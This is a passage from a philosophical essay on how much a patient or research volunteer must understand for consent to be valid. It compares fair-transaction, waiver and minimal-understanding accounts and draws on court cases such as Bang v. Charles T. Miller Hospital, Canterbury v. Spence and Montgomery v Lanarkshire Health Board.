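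Jansen's reading is more convincing. The volunteer can complain about the attempted deception, but it is hard to see how they could complain about the trial procedures, which they knew about and accepted. The researcher is reckless to go ahead without knowing that the volunteer knows the risks, and this recklessness explains why the researcher acts wrongly even if the consent was valid. On Dougherty's view too, a failure to disclose undermines consent only if it explains why the person agreed, and here it does not.

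So fair treatment is not always necessary for valid consent, and the transcription error case suggests that it is not always sufficient. Miller and Wertheimer are more convincing about blame. If a researcher has explained a low-risk study well and has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, we would not call the researcher a wrongdoer because one participant misunderstood it.

### Consent as a limited waiver

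A patient who agrees to knee surgery sets aside her right not to be cut, but only for one surgical team and one operation. Manson and O'Neill call consent a waiver in this sense. As *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* summarizes their view, consent waives important ethical requirements "in limited ways and particular contexts".

A waiver only works if both people know what it covers, so Manson and O'Neill pay close attention to communication. In *How to rethink informed consent*, a chapter of their 2007 book, they argue that the usual picture of information, as content that flows from one person to another, leaves out the act of communicating. If that picture were complete, a doctor would only need to decide how much content to send. But a doctor who informs a patient is addressing another person, and this can go wrong even if every sentence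 is true. The doctor might use terms the patient doesn't understand, or mention a serious danger in the middle of forty trivial ones.

Manson and O'Neill, then, require the consent-receiver to make an honest and intelligible proposal that includes what is relevant to the consent-giver's decision, and the consent-giver to understand that proposal. The patient with the bad knee must know what the surgeons want to do that they would have no right to do without her consent. She will usually also need to know about the serious risks, because a surgeon who described the operation but left out a real chance of death would mislead her. But she does not need to understand every fact a hospital might put on a form.

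Dougherty reads Manson and O'Neill as requiring comprehensive understanding. This is right in the sense that the patient has to understand any fact the surgeon has to communicate, since a message the patient does not follow has not been communicated. But Manson and O'Neill want consent-receivers to convey fewer things, and to convey them successfully, rather than have patients master a long list of facts. *Testing Treatments' Rethinking informed consent* quotes a passage near the end of their book in which they call the informed consent requirements of the previous fifty years a "juggernaut" and hope to see them "reformed and reduced".

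The term "waiver" describes what consent does, but showing what a person must know to give consent takes a further argument. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a seminar talk published by the University of Oxford, Gopal Sreenivasan argues that valid consent does not require people to understand the standard disclosure at all. Faden and Beauchamp could also agree that consent waives a right, but add that only a person who acts with substantial understanding can waive it.

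Evidence about comprehension is a problem for Manson and O'Neill's standard, as it is for Faden and Beauchamp's. *The reality of informed consent*, a review by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), found that patients often fail to understand even basic points about what they have agreed to. A shorter and clearer message should help, but some people will still not follow it. Suppose a volunteer in the first depression trial listens to three honest explanations and still believes that the doctor will choose the drug. If the investigators had to communicate the randomization, Manson and O'Neill should say that the communication failed. Miller and Wertheimer can say that the consent is valid, because the investigators have done all that fairness requires and the mistake is harmless.

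### Unread forms and known mistakes

On Kaaya's version of the fair transaction account, the consent-receiver must provide relevant information in a form that people can follow, and the consent-giver is expected to make some effort to learn the main facts. A volunteer who ignores a clear one-page description of a harmless survey therefore cannot complain of unfair treatment.

This excuse weakens as the risk grows. Kaaya thinks that in high-risk research, fairness may require researchers to check that participants have understood. If the same holds for surgery, Ellen's surgeon cannot rely on her having had a chance to read the form. People also need a real chance to read and understand it. A commenter on PRIM&R's post complained of consent forms that run to 18, 24 or even 32 pages and are harder to read than *The Economist*. Handing someone such a form shortly before an operation does not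 seem a fair way to inform them, even if everything in it is true.

It is harder to say whether one can fairly rely on consent that one *knows* to be ignorant. Much of Miller and Wertheimer's argument concerns the burden of finding out what people have understood. An investigator who has just heard a volunteer say "I'm glad you'll be picking the right drug for me" does not have that burden. The investigator could correct the mistake in one sentence and would be taking advantage of the volunteer by keeping quiet.

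If the volunteer still misunderstands after the investigator tries to explain, the investigator must either enroll someone who is mistaken or exclude someone who wants to join. Miller and Wertheimer's argument about respect gives a decent reason to enroll them in the trial of two standard treatments, but not in the placebo trial, where the volunteer may be joining only because they expect treatment they might not get. So it can be fair to accept consent from someone known to be mistaken, but only after a real attempt to correct the mistake, and only if it is unlikely to deprive them of anything they care about.

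### When one party knows far more

Explanations cannot always give two people the same knowledge. Kaaya describes how Miller and Wertheimer deal with this by comparing consent in research to consumer protection. Restaurant customers do not inspect the kitchens, because health regulations protect them. Mortgage borrowers often cannot understand every term of the contract, so financial regulators should protect them from exploitative terms. The subprime mortgage crisis of 2008 shows what can happen when this oversight fails. In research, ethics committees provide this protection, and Miller and Wertheimer regard them as part of what makes the transaction fair.

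This is a sensible answer, but it needs a standard for the inspectors to apply. Taylor complains that Miller and Wertheimer, who admit they lack a full theory of fairness and rely on common judgments about coercion, deception and exploitation, have no developed account of fair terms. Kaaya replies that courts do justice without a complete theory of it. That is true of easy cases, but common judgments are least reliable when one side knows much more than the other, because the weaker party may not notice that anything is unfair.

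In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, gave biological samples to Arizona State University for what they believed was research on the genetics of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and population migration. Tribe members found these studies stigmatizing and contrary to their cultural values, and a dispute with the university followed. They had signed a document broad enough to permit the later work, and Kaaya considers the consent legally valid. But Kaaya thinks it failed morally because nobody had made clear to the tribe how widely researchers might use the samples.

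Kaaya holds that consent to studies nobody has designed yet falls short of the autonomy conditions but can still make it permissible for researchers to go ahead. The institution must be open about who will decide on future uses, what the law allows, and what will happen if people withdraw. Kaaya also examined biobanks' consent documents and found that most of the information was consistent with the law but could still give readers false beliefs about how researchers might use their data and what withdrawing would achieve.

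By this standard, a lawful document can be unfair because an ordinary person is likely to misunderstand it. So Kaaya cannot entirely dispense with understanding. It may be permissible for an institution to act on the consent of a participant who misunderstands, but the institution must communicate in a way that most people would understand. On this version of the account, fairness mainly determines who bears the consequences when a participant misunderstands a reasonable explanation.

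### Lowering the bar

Companies and governments that need many people to agree have an interest in a lower standard for consent. Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that American law often gives them one. Clicking a box can create a contract even if the customer doesn't know the terms and has no realistic alternative. Courts routinely accept guilty pleas from defendants with hardly any bargaining power.

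Levinson and Pozen distinguish the conditions for *meaningful* consent, such as adequate information and freedom from pressure, from those for *feasible* consent, which determine whether people can reach agreement at a reasonable cost. When a system depends on a huge number of agreements, lawmakers and judges tend to sacrifice meaningful consent to keep consent feasible. Levinson and Pozen think this responds to the failure of consent by "defining it out of existence". The usual reasons for relying on consent are that people know their own interests and should run their own lives, and neither applies well to someone who clicks a box without knowing what it means.

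Their target is the law in general, but the criticism also raises a problem for one of Miller and Wertheimer's arguments. Even defenders of the standard rarely condemn research in which participants misunderstand what they have joined, and Miller and Wertheimer take this as a sign that the standard is too high. But people can tolerate bad consent because the alternative is too burdensome. Hardly anyone tries to stop online shopping, for example, and that does not show that shoppers have validly agreed to terms they never saw.

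Miller and Wertheimer have a good defense against the rest of the charge. Under a fairness standard, not every click or plea would be valid, since hidden terms and unfair pressure can invalidate consent. In that respect the standard is stricter than autonomous authorization, which allows a one-sided contract if the weaker party fully understands and freely accepts it.

Defenders of a lower standard can also argue that a high one harms people. Levinson and Pozen acknowledge that even imperfect consent can reflect what people want and leave them some room to choose, and that too strict a standard would expose a great many ordinary contracts to challenge. In medicine, a strict standard would stop people from joining trials that are good for them. A patient excluded from the first depression trial for failing a comprehension test loses something they wanted and gets no protection in return, because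 the trial was no riskier than ordinary care.

This reply is much weaker for plea bargains. A defendant may want to plead guilty only because the prosecutor is threatening a far longer sentence after a trial. If courts refused to accept pleas obtained this way, the defendant would lose the deal, but prosecutors might have to stop making the threat. So whether a strict standard deprives people of a good transaction depends partly on whether the stronger party would offer better terms if it had to.

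Raising disclosure standards may not help much. Levinson and Pozen report that disclosure rules often leave people with too little information, too much, or the wrong kind. Lawmakers can instead ban certain terms, or impose *fiduciary duties* on technology companies that hold people's data, which require the companies to look after those people's interests. These measures protect people who do not understand what they have agreed to, but they also take away options that some people want, such as free services in exchange for personal data.

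Miller and Wertheimer's comparison with restaurants already points toward this kind of protection. Someone who orders fish decides what they will eat, and doesn't need to understand how the kitchen stores it. The health inspector, not their consent, protects them from food poisoning.

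## What it takes to know what one is authorizing

On the minimal understanding view, patients and research volunteers who consent must know what they are permitting, but they need not know the consequences. Similarly, a diner must know that they are ordering fish but can leave its storage to the kitchen. Gopal Sreenivasan defended an early version of this view in *The Lancet* in 2003. According to Dougherty, Sreenivasan thought that people who join a study need to understand only what consenting means and, in basic terms, what they will undergo, such as injections.

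### Sreenivasan's argument and Bromwich's reply

Many research participants do not understand what researchers tell them. If ethics committees required understanding, they would have to stop a good deal of valuable research, so Sreenivasan thinks the requirement needs a very strong justification. The most plausible one is that people who understand a trial can protect their own interests. But those interests are already safe in trials that have passed ethical review, have gone beyond the first stage of testing in people, and offer each participant benefits that outweigh the risks, without counting any benefit to future patients. Someone who misjudges the risks of such a trial is no worse off for it, and Sreenivasan concludes that their consent can still be valid.

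Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, also attributes the usual standard to confusing an ethical aspiration with a minimum requirement. Researchers explain a trial hoping that people will understand it, but it does not follow that the explanation has to succeed, or that the researchers alone are responsible if it fails.

Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that no trial fits the argument. Even a comparison of two standard treatments, like Miller and Wertheimer's first depression trial, usually involves extra blood draws, scans or biopsies. These carry risks without benefiting the participant, so joining is slightly worse than getting ordinary care. A few studies need no extra procedures because they only record how patients fare. But their participants correctly believe that they are receiving care meant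 to help them, so they have no misconception to excuse.

This seems too quick. Sreenivasan asks that a trial's benefits outweigh its risks, not that the trial be as good as ordinary care in every respect, and one extra blood draw need not make the risks greater than the benefits. Researchers could also assign two standard treatments at random and rely on routine records. A participant who thought the doctor had picked their treatment would be mistaken but no worse off. So there are probably some trials like those Sreenivasan describes. Bromwich is right, though, that the argument does not extend to low-risk research in general, because it depends on the trial being good for the participant.

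A deeper problem with appealing to interests is that serving people's interests doesn't remove the need for their permission. A doctor needs permission to inject a sleeping patient even if the drug would help. Sreenivasan accepts that nobody can consent in complete ignorance, but if a trial is good for the participants anyway, their interests don't explain why they should need even the basic description.

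Sreenivasan also suggests that when a trial is good for people, ignorant consent should count for as much as ignorant refusal. Bromwich answers that a person who ignorantly refuses a procedure may miss a benefit, but nobody violates their rights by leaving them alone. If they ignorantly agree, a surgeon who cuts them intrudes on their body without permission. Keeping a protection therefore takes less understanding than giving it up. Dougherty has a similar case, in which a patient is too drunk to consent to anti-nausea medicine. If the patient asks for it, the staff might be allowed to give it for the patient's own good, but it doesn't follow that they could force it on a patient who refuses.

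### Three things to understand

Millum and Bromwich reach a standard close to Sreenivasan's without appealing to interests. They ask what a person must understand to count as consenting to one act rather than another, or as consenting at all.

A consent-giver must understand that they are giving consent. In one of Millum and Bromwich's examples, a physician asks to draw a patient's blood, and the patient thinks the question is about traffic on the highway. The patient's "yes" is not consent to anything. A consent-giver must also know how to give or refuse consent, for instance that signing a form counts as agreeing. Finally, they must understand what they are being asked to permit. If the patient says yes because they think the physician wants to bill their credit card, they have at most permitted a charge to the card.

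This account leaves out risks and purposes because a person can agree to something without knowing either. Suppose a researcher testing a new tuberculosis drug asks to do X to a volunteer. The volunteer might ask what the risks of X are or why the researcher wants to do it. They might also agree without asking, as people lend a car for an hour without knowing what the trip is for. But a volunteer who has no idea what X is cannot agree to X. They can only ask what the researcher is proposing to do, and until they know, any agreement they give is to something else.

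This is a good argument that people must know what they are permitting, but a weaker argument that they need to know nothing more. It shows that someone can *consent* to X without knowing the risks, but that consent can still be invalid. A person with a gun to their head may understand what they are agreeing to, yet their consent releases nobody from a duty. Ignorance of a serious risk might also invalidate consent that someone has given.

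Millum and Bromwich therefore also rely on cases in which consent seems valid despite ignorance. One is the loan of the car, and another is a trial of a drug whose risks the researchers themselves don't know. Neither person is entirely ignorant, however. Anyone who lends a car has a fair idea of what can happen to it in an hour, and people who join drug trials can usually be expected to know that new drugs may have unknown effects. These cases count against requiring a grasp of *every* important risk. They don't show that a patient could validly agree to brain surgery with no idea that it was dangerous. (Millum and Bromwich do think researchers must disclose the risks they know about, but for a different reason: withholding them can give the researcher illegitimate control over the decision.)

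The standard is also less minimal than its name suggests. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) describes Dawn, who sees an advertisement for a study of how genes affect people's response to an asthma drug, with a few hospital visits over a month and pay of up to $260. She gives up on the consent form within two minutes and later tells the investigator that the study seems straightforward. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may well be valid, but that has to depend on what was in the pages she skipped. If they describe a nurse taking blood at each visit, and Dawn expects only to use an inhaler and answer questions, then she has not understood what she is permitting, and the nurse will need to ask her again.

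### One act under many descriptions

To know what they are authorizing, a person has to know it under some description, and every act has many descriptions. Millum and Bromwich take the example of drawing blood. One could describe it as doing something to a person's body, or as moving the tip of a steel cylinder north-northeast at three kilometers an hour until it touches the skin at 15:04. One could also mention the purpose, such as growing stem cells, or the risk of bruising and infection. A description of what happens to the molecules might be accurate, but neither the doctor nor the patient would understand it.

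Millum and Bromwich choose among these descriptions by asking what consent is for. Because consent changes the rights and duties between two people, the person giving it has to understand how those rights and duties will change. A doctor who wants to draw blood is asking the patient to waive their right against having a needle put into their vein and blood removed. The patient must therefore know about the needle and the blood. They have no separate right concerning the needle's compass direction, so they don't need to know it.

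Suppose the patient agrees to let the doctor "draw" their blood, thinking that the doctor is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it. The patient has agreed to something, and the doctor has used the right words, but they do not share an understanding of the part that needs permission. Walker, whom Dougherty quotes, proposes a similar test, on which a doctor must make sure the patient understands the procedure under the descriptions that make it wrong to perform without specific consent.

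The answer is attractive because it connects what a person must know to what their consent does. However, it can only be as precise as our account of people's rights. If my only relevant right is that nobody pierce my skin without my permission, I need to know about the needle. If I also have a right not to be exposed to serious danger without my permission, then an injection that might blind me requires a permission that an ordinary injection does not, and I don't fully know what I am permitting until I know about the danger. Millum and Bromwich need the narrower list of rights to keep risks out of the description of what is authorized, and defenders of autonomous authorization have little reason to accept that list.

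### How context fixes the scope of consent

The *scope* of consent is the set of actions that it permits. People rarely state it explicitly. Millum and Bromwich imagine that Shannon asks Yusef, "May I kiss you?" and he says yes. Shannon no longer has a duty not to kiss him, but everyone else still does, and she still may not cut his hair. In most settings he has agreed to a kiss on the mouth, cheeks or neck, now or very soon, so she has to ask again if she wants to kiss him tomorrow. Both of them understand all this without saying it.

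The same is true when a clinician asks a patient who wants a diagnosis, "Can I draw your blood?" Both take this to mean drawing a small amount of blood from one arm with a thin needle. The patient's agreement doesn't cover a needle in the foot. A clinician who took two pints and then said "But you agreed I could draw blood!" would be deliberately misreading the agreement.

Shared background knowledge can therefore replace much of the explanation. Bromwich and Rid, in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, point out that someone who asks a hairdresser to take a couple of inches off does not need to hear what a haircut is. They think researchers who have clearly explained a study with three blood draws can usually presume, without testing, that a competent adult has understood. But researchers must not accept consent from someone who is substantially ignorant of what they are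 authorizing.

Context sometimes leaves the scope of consent unclear. Millum and Bromwich test their account on Vincent, who agrees to let Dr. Al-Bishi put a needle into his arm to take a muscle sample. The biopsy requires a gun needle, which is much wider than the hypodermic needle used for drawing blood. The consent form describes the gun needle accurately, and Dr. Al-Bishi offers to show him the equipment, but Vincent is squeamish and doesn't look. He imagines a hypodermic needle, and he would have refused if he had known how wide the real one was.

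The mere fact that Vincent pictured the wrong needle cannot matter. If Freya texts Massimo that she is waiting outside in her car, and he expects a red Corvette but finds a white Mini, she has still told him where she is. But Vincent's consent also cannot cover everything the word "needle" covers, since that would include the needle of a gramophone. Millum and Bromwich borrow H. P. Grice's idea from the philosophy of language that people convey more than their words literally mean by relying on each other to be cooperative and relevant. On the version they adopt from Jennifer Saul, successful communication is the overlap between what a speaker means to convey and what the listener takes them to convey. The consent covers the most specific category that both parties had in mind.

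| What Dr. Al-Bishi means | What Vincent takes her to mean | What he has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A gun needle | A medical needle | The gun needle |
| A medical needle | A hypodermic needle | A hypodermic needle only |
| A gun needle | A hypodermic needle | Nothing |

In the top row, Vincent may never have heard of gun needles. Millum and Bromwich think he can still permit the use of one, because he knows what a medical needle is and would agree that a gun needle is one if he saw it. On their view, a layperson's grasp of a broad category is enough. It does not matter here that he would have refused, though it would for Taylor.

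The bottom row is strange because Vincent believed that she was asking to use a hypodermic needle, and he agreed. If she had then changed her mind and used one, it is hard to see what he could complain about. Millum and Bromwich get their result because they think consent has to be communicated. They defend this with a case in which you ask to borrow a friend's car and the friend promises to think about it. You correctly predict that the friend will say yes, and you take the car. The friend can reasonably object that they hadn't given permission yet. But Vincent had said yes, so the car case does not quite settle his.

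It may also be impossible to tell which row describes Vincent. He imagined a thin needle, but he may never have thought about whether Dr. Al-Bishi was asking about thin needles or about whichever needle a biopsy needs. In practice, Dr. Al-Bishi would do better to show him the needle.

### Intending consent and aiming it

Dougherty gives two explanations of why consent might require a basic grasp of the act. One, the *intentionality rationale*, starts from the idea that people give permission partly by willing that someone have it. On this view, consent is intentional, and people can't do something intentionally without being aware that they are doing it. To intentionally permit a biopsy, a patient must be aware of permitting a biopsy, and so must know which act that is.

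The *targeting rationale* concerns which acts consent covers. If the acts a person permits are the ones they think they are permitting, they cannot consent to an act they don't grasp. The patient who expected a sketch intended to consent to a drawing, while the patient who thought the question was about traffic did not intend to consent to anything.

Dougherty's Tube case shows that the consent-giver does not need a true belief about what will happen, though either explanation might seem to require one. A nurse tells a patient that the physician will pass a tube down their throat and take cells from their stomach lining. The patient is sure that the nurse is wrong, because last time the tube held a camera. The patient says not to waste time on the matter, since they are happy to consent to either a biopsy or photographs. The physician performs the biopsy.

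The patient's belief that nobody would remove any cells was a mistake about the basic nature of the procedure, but the consent is plainly valid. Dougherty concludes that the patient must be able to *conceive* of the act but need not predict it. Taylor's lung biopsy patient was also wrong about what would happen, but she had never agreed to an incision.

Bair, in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, complains that institutions treat understanding as a private mental state that follows from receiving information. The patient in the Tube case, who has received the information and rejected it, would fail a quiz about what will happen next. Hospitals would do better to ask which procedures the patient is willing to allow.

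The Tube case also shows that a person can permit a set of acts without knowing which one will take place. The patient could describe both acts in the set, but people often cannot list every act they are permitting.

### Agreeing to a surprise

In one of Dougherty's cases, a friend asks for permission to spring a surprise on Cameron without saying what it will be, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to consent intentionally to whatever the surprise turns out to be, despite having almost no idea what it is. Dougherty presents this as a new objection to the view that consent requires a basic grasp of the act. A defender of that view could reply that Cameron does grasp the act, as "a surprise", but if so thin a description is enough, the requirement excludes hardly anything.

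The friend has not improperly withheld the details from Cameron. In Dougherty's view, someone who agrees to a surprise gives up the right to be told what it will be. But giving up that right does not mean permitting everything. If the surprise were a punch, Cameron would admit to being surprised but could fairly complain that they had not agreed to this. A defender of the requirement can explain that Cameron implicitly understood what sorts of thing a friendly surprise might involve and consented to anything of those sorts, which did not include a punch.

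Harm could explain why the consent excludes the punch, but it does not explain every complaint Cameron could make. Dougherty notes that someone could require Cameron to know about any risk of harm without requiring any grasp of the act. Yet if the friend quietly cut off a lock of Cameron's hair, Cameron could object despite not being injured. So Cameron's implicit understanding does seem to limit the consent. Cameron could not have listed the permitted surprises in advance, but could have sorted most examples into those they meant to allow and those they did not. We rely on the same ability when we ask someone to decorate a room or order for the table.

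In Dougherty's hardest version, the friend gently strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm, which makes Cameron's fingers contract. Cameron has never felt this and had no idea that anyone could do it, so Cameron cannot have had it in mind, even implicitly. Still, it is somewhat tempting to think that the consent covers it.

A defender of the requirement can reply that Cameron did not consent, because nobody can grant a permission they cannot conceive of, but that the friend may still have done nothing wrong. Cameron showed that they wanted a new experience by agreeing to the surprise, and it may be enough to follow what a person wants when consent is impossible. Dougherty is inclined to accept this reply but finds the debate "delicately balanced", and so endorses the requirement only tentatively.

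One problem with the reply is that the friend could have had the same evidence of what Cameron wanted without asking, by learning from Cameron's diary that Cameron longed for strange new sensations. Even then, stroking Cameron's arm unasked would seem presumptuous. The request therefore appears to matter for its own sake, which suggests that Cameron's answer was a permission after all.

A simpler explanation is that Cameron could conceive of the act but not of its effect. A light touch on the arm is what one might expect of a friendly surprise. Millum and Bromwich say something similar about Ezra, who has never had sex and agrees to have it with his partner. He doesn't know what it will feel like, but he knows how and where she will touch him, and that is what he is permitting. Some difficulty remains, because making someone's fingers move may be a further thing done to them and not just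 a feeling that follows. If it is, Cameron permitted the touch but not the movement.

### When a description is too thin

A general description, such as "a medical needle" or "a biopsy or some photographs", can support valid consent. Even "something to your body" could be enough from a masseur whose client knows the usual routine. A description is too thin when, even given the context, the two people don't share an idea of what it rules out.

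Teaching hospitals that relied on general consent for pelvic examinations under anesthesia failed this test if their patients had pictured students only taking notes at the bedside. Hospital and patient then had different understandings of what the consent allowed, and on Millum and Bromwich's account it covered only what both understood it to allow. If Ellen knows that the surgeon will remove her gallbladder, she does not need to know about the clamps. But if she knows only that she is having "an operation on her stomach", and assumes that the surgeon will repair something, she has not permitted the surgeon to take anything out.

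When people cannot describe the acts they are permitting, they can sometimes describe limits instead. Cameron might tell a friend, "Do anything you like, as long as it doesn't hurt and is over in a minute." The friend could then do things that Cameron has never imagined, and both would know roughly where the permission ends. Cameron still knows what they are authorizing, but that knowledge is partly about consequences, because Cameron has defined the permitted acts by their effects. Such limits are easy to get wrong. The friend could painlessly cut off a lock of Cameron's hair within a minute, and Cameron can rule out only the things that they think to mention or that the friend can be expected to know Cameron would mind.

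## Where the act ends and its consequences begin

The minimal understanding view requires a line between an act and its consequences. A surgeon's incision is clearly part of the operation, and a blood clot a month later is clearly a consequence. But some effects that patients care about a great deal are hard to classify as either.

### One operation or two

In April 1953 Helmer Bang, who had trouble urinating, consulted Frederic Foley, a surgeon in St. Paul, Minnesota. The next day Foley examined him in the hospital, decided that part of Bang's prostate had to come out, and removed it. Foley also cut Bang's spermatic cords, which made him sterile. Bang sued for assault or unauthorized operation.

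Foley testified that he had told Bang on the operating table what he had found, and Bang had agreed to a prostate operation. He couldn't remember whether he had mentioned the cords, and said that cutting them was routine in men of Bang's age. Bang testified that nobody had said anything to him on the table beyond a morning greeting, and he had thought the problem was his bladder. But he admitted that he had set no limits and had left it to Foley to do the right thing.

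The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Minnesota Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Gallagher (1958) wrote for the court in *Bang v. Charles T. Miller Hospital* that a jury should have decided whether Bang consented to the cutting of his cords.

Put that way, the case doesn't require a view about consequences. Foley could have operated on the prostate and left the cords alone, at some risk of infection, so cutting them was a further act that needed permission. Gallagher relied on *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), in which a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear, but the surgeon found the left ear in worse condition and operated on it instead. Both patients could object to being cut without permission, whatever the effects.

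However, Gallagher also wrote that, when there is no emergency, a patient in Bang's position should be told that cutting the cords would sterilize him and that leaving them might lead to a serious infection. So it would not have been enough for Foley to say, "I will also cut your spermatic cords." A man who knew little anatomy could agree to that without realizing it would leave him sterile.

Dougherty uses a version of the case that is harder for the minimal understanding view, in which removing the prostate itself causes sterility, without a second cut. The physician doesn't mention sterility, and the patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the form. Dougherty thinks the physician wrongs the patient by operating, since the patient agreed only because the physician failed to tell him something he was owed. That seems right whether sterility is part of the act or a consequence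 of it, and Millum and Bromwich can agree, because they also require disclosure.

But suppose the physician did disclose, in plain words on the consent form, that the operation causes sterility, and the patient skipped that line. Nobody has hidden anything, so whether his consent is valid on the minimal understanding view depends on whether sterility is part of what he permitted.

### Certainty, closeness and separate rights

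Whether an effect is certain to follow is a poor test of whether it is part of the act. The test fits the feeling that the surgeon *makes* the man sterile, whereas an infection is something that might happen to him. But surgery is also certain to leave the patient tired the next day, and nobody would say that a patient who hadn't thought of this failed to consent to the operation. If the operation sterilized only 95 men in every 100, the test would treat sterility like a one-in-a-thousand complication, which would be strange. And a patient can permit an act that may never happen, such as the removal of a lump if the surgeon finds it suspicious.

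Perhaps whether an effect is part of the act depends on how closely it follows. Closeness in the chain of causes is a better test than closeness in time, which fails because an allergic reaction can begin seconds after an injection and still be a side effect, while a nurse who takes out the stitches two weeks later is carrying out part of the agreed treatment. Once the cords are cut, nothing else has to happen for the man to be sterile, but an infection needs bacteria to get in and multiply. It is natural to say that Foley sterilized Bang *by* cutting his cords, as if cutting and sterilizing were one act under two descriptions.

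However, we can also say that a surgeon paralyzed a patient by nicking a nerve. Paralysis may follow from the nick as directly as sterility follows from the cut, but it was only a risk when the patient agreed. So how closely a result follows from an act helps settle what the surgeon did, but not what the patient had to know beforehand.

The third possibility comes from Millum and Bromwich's idea that people must understand which rights they are giving up. We can ask whether causing the effect in some other way, without permission, would wrong the patient. If someone made a man sterile by slipping a drug into his coffee, the man could object to being made sterile as well as to having his coffee drugged. Causing sterility therefore seems to need its own permission, which a man hasn't given if he doesn't know that the operation will make him sterile.

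This is the most promising test, but it includes a great deal. Giving someone a bad headache by drugging their coffee would also wrong them, yet Millum and Bromwich don't think a patient has to know that a lumbar puncture can cause one. They can say that the doctor only exposes the patient to the risk of a headache rather than giving them one, but then they need to explain why exposing someone to a risk doesn't require permission.

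Exposing people to a risk without their consent is sometimes permissible. We all impose small risks on strangers when we drive, for example. But someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger at a sleeping neighbor has wronged the neighbor even if the gun doesn't fire. People seem to have a right not to be exposed to some risks, and a substantial chance of dying in surgery is plausibly one of them.

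Combining certainty with separate rights gives a fairly workable test. A patient must know about an effect if the doctor expects it to happen and if causing it without permission would be a wrong in itself. The patient must therefore understand that an operation will cause sterility, but not that it might cause a rare complication. This test no longer separates acts from consequences, because sterility is a consequence. It also means that Ellen, who signed without reading the form, need not know that her operation could kill her, as long as death is unlikely. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must also require patients to understand serious risks, which is close to Dougherty's view that they must understand the major ones.

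### Battery and negligence

Judges have had to draw a line between a procedure and its consequences, because a patient who sues a doctor has to say what the doctor did wrong. In the English case *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), a woman had severe pain around a surgical scar. A specialist injected phenol near her spine to block the nerves, and she lost the feeling in her right leg. She argued that she had not really consented because the doctor hadn't explained this risk. Mr Justice Bristow held that a patient who understands "in broad terms" the nature of the procedure and agrees to it has given real consent. A patient who complains that the doctor didn't mention a risk must sue for negligence, not battery. As an example of battery, Bristow mentioned a boy who went into hospital to have his tonsils out and was circumcised by mistake.

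American courts have moved the same way. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) quotes *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), in which the California Supreme Court reserved battery for operations the patient had not consented to.

A doctor who avoids battery may still be negligent, and negligence law requires doctors to disclose much more. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon operated on a nineteen-year-old's back without telling him of a roughly one percent risk of paralysis, and the patient ended up partly paralyzed. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors must disclose *material* risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person, in the position the doctor knows or should know the patient to be in, would be likely to give it weight in deciding.

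The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders got stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor is or should be aware that *this* patient would be likely to care about it. So if a patient has told her surgeon that she dreads losing her sense of smell, the surgeon has to mention a small risk of that even if most people would ignore it. The court added that doctors don't fulfill this duty by overwhelming patients with technical details or routinely getting them to sign a form.

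*Montgomery* does not fit well with the view that consent is permission for an act plus information about its effects. Labor would have begun whether or not anyone permitted it. The obstetrician's main fault was failing to discuss the alternative, a caesarean, which denied Montgomery the chance to choose it.

*Chatterton* held that a patient who knows the broad nature of the procedure has given "real" consent, but this is weak support for the minimal understanding view, because judges had other reasons to keep battery narrow. As Sommers notes, a wrongful touching is battery even if it does no harm, whereas in negligence the patient must also prove that the doctor's silence led to an injury. If every undisclosed risk invalidated consent in battery, a surgeon who forgot to mention one would be liable even after a perfect operation. Judges can reasonably want to avoid this without thinking that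 the patient released the surgeon from a moral duty.

In American law, whether a patient can sue for battery can also depend on whether the doctor lied. The Arizona Supreme Court held in 2003 that a patient can sue for battery if a health care provider obtained consent by fraud or misrepresentation. Yet a patient whose doctor lies about a risk may understand just as much as one whose doctor forgets to mention it. If only the patient who was lied to can sue for battery, the difference must come from the doctor's conduct, as the fair transaction account would suggest, and not from where the act ends.

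### Lies about the act and lies about the inducement

Criminal lawyers similarly distinguish *fraud in the factum*, a lie about the act itself, from *fraud in the inducement*, a lie about something else that leads the person to agree. The first defeats consent, but the second traditionally doesn't.

In *R v Dee* (1884), a woman had sex with a man she mistook for her husband. An Irish court held that this was rape because the man's identity was part of the essence of the act. By contrast, in *People v. Fitzpatrick* (1890), a New York case that Sommers describes, a young man boarded a ship to Mexico because he had been promised railroad work at 35 US dollars a month, when the job paid one Mexican dollar. The court held that this was not kidnapping and called the false promise "a shabby trick, but not a crime".

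Two years earlier, though, another New York court had upheld a kidnapping conviction in a very similar case. John De Leon persuaded a young woman to sail to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. Like the railroad worker, she knew that she was boarding a ship and roughly where it was going, and De Leon lied about what awaited her there. If the promised job was part of the journey she agreed to, so that De Leon took her on a different one, the same reasoning applies to the railroad worker, who agreed to a journey to a well-paid job. The lie to the woman was far worse, and that probably explains the different verdicts better than any difference in how closely each lie concerned the voyage.

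The distinction also conflicts with much of the rest of the law, where judges often say that fraud destroys all consent. It survives most clearly in the law on sex. McJunkin, in *Deconstructing Rape by Fraud*, observes that courts rarely treat sex obtained by deception as rape, although the deception may greatly affect whether the person agreed voluntarily.

*Not What I Agreed To* offers a way to keep something like the distinction without saying that deception makes consent invalid. When a man secretly removes a condom, his partner has given valid consent, but to a different act. A white lie doesn't make the act different from the one agreed to. The conventions that govern what people's words mean partly determine which act they agreed to.

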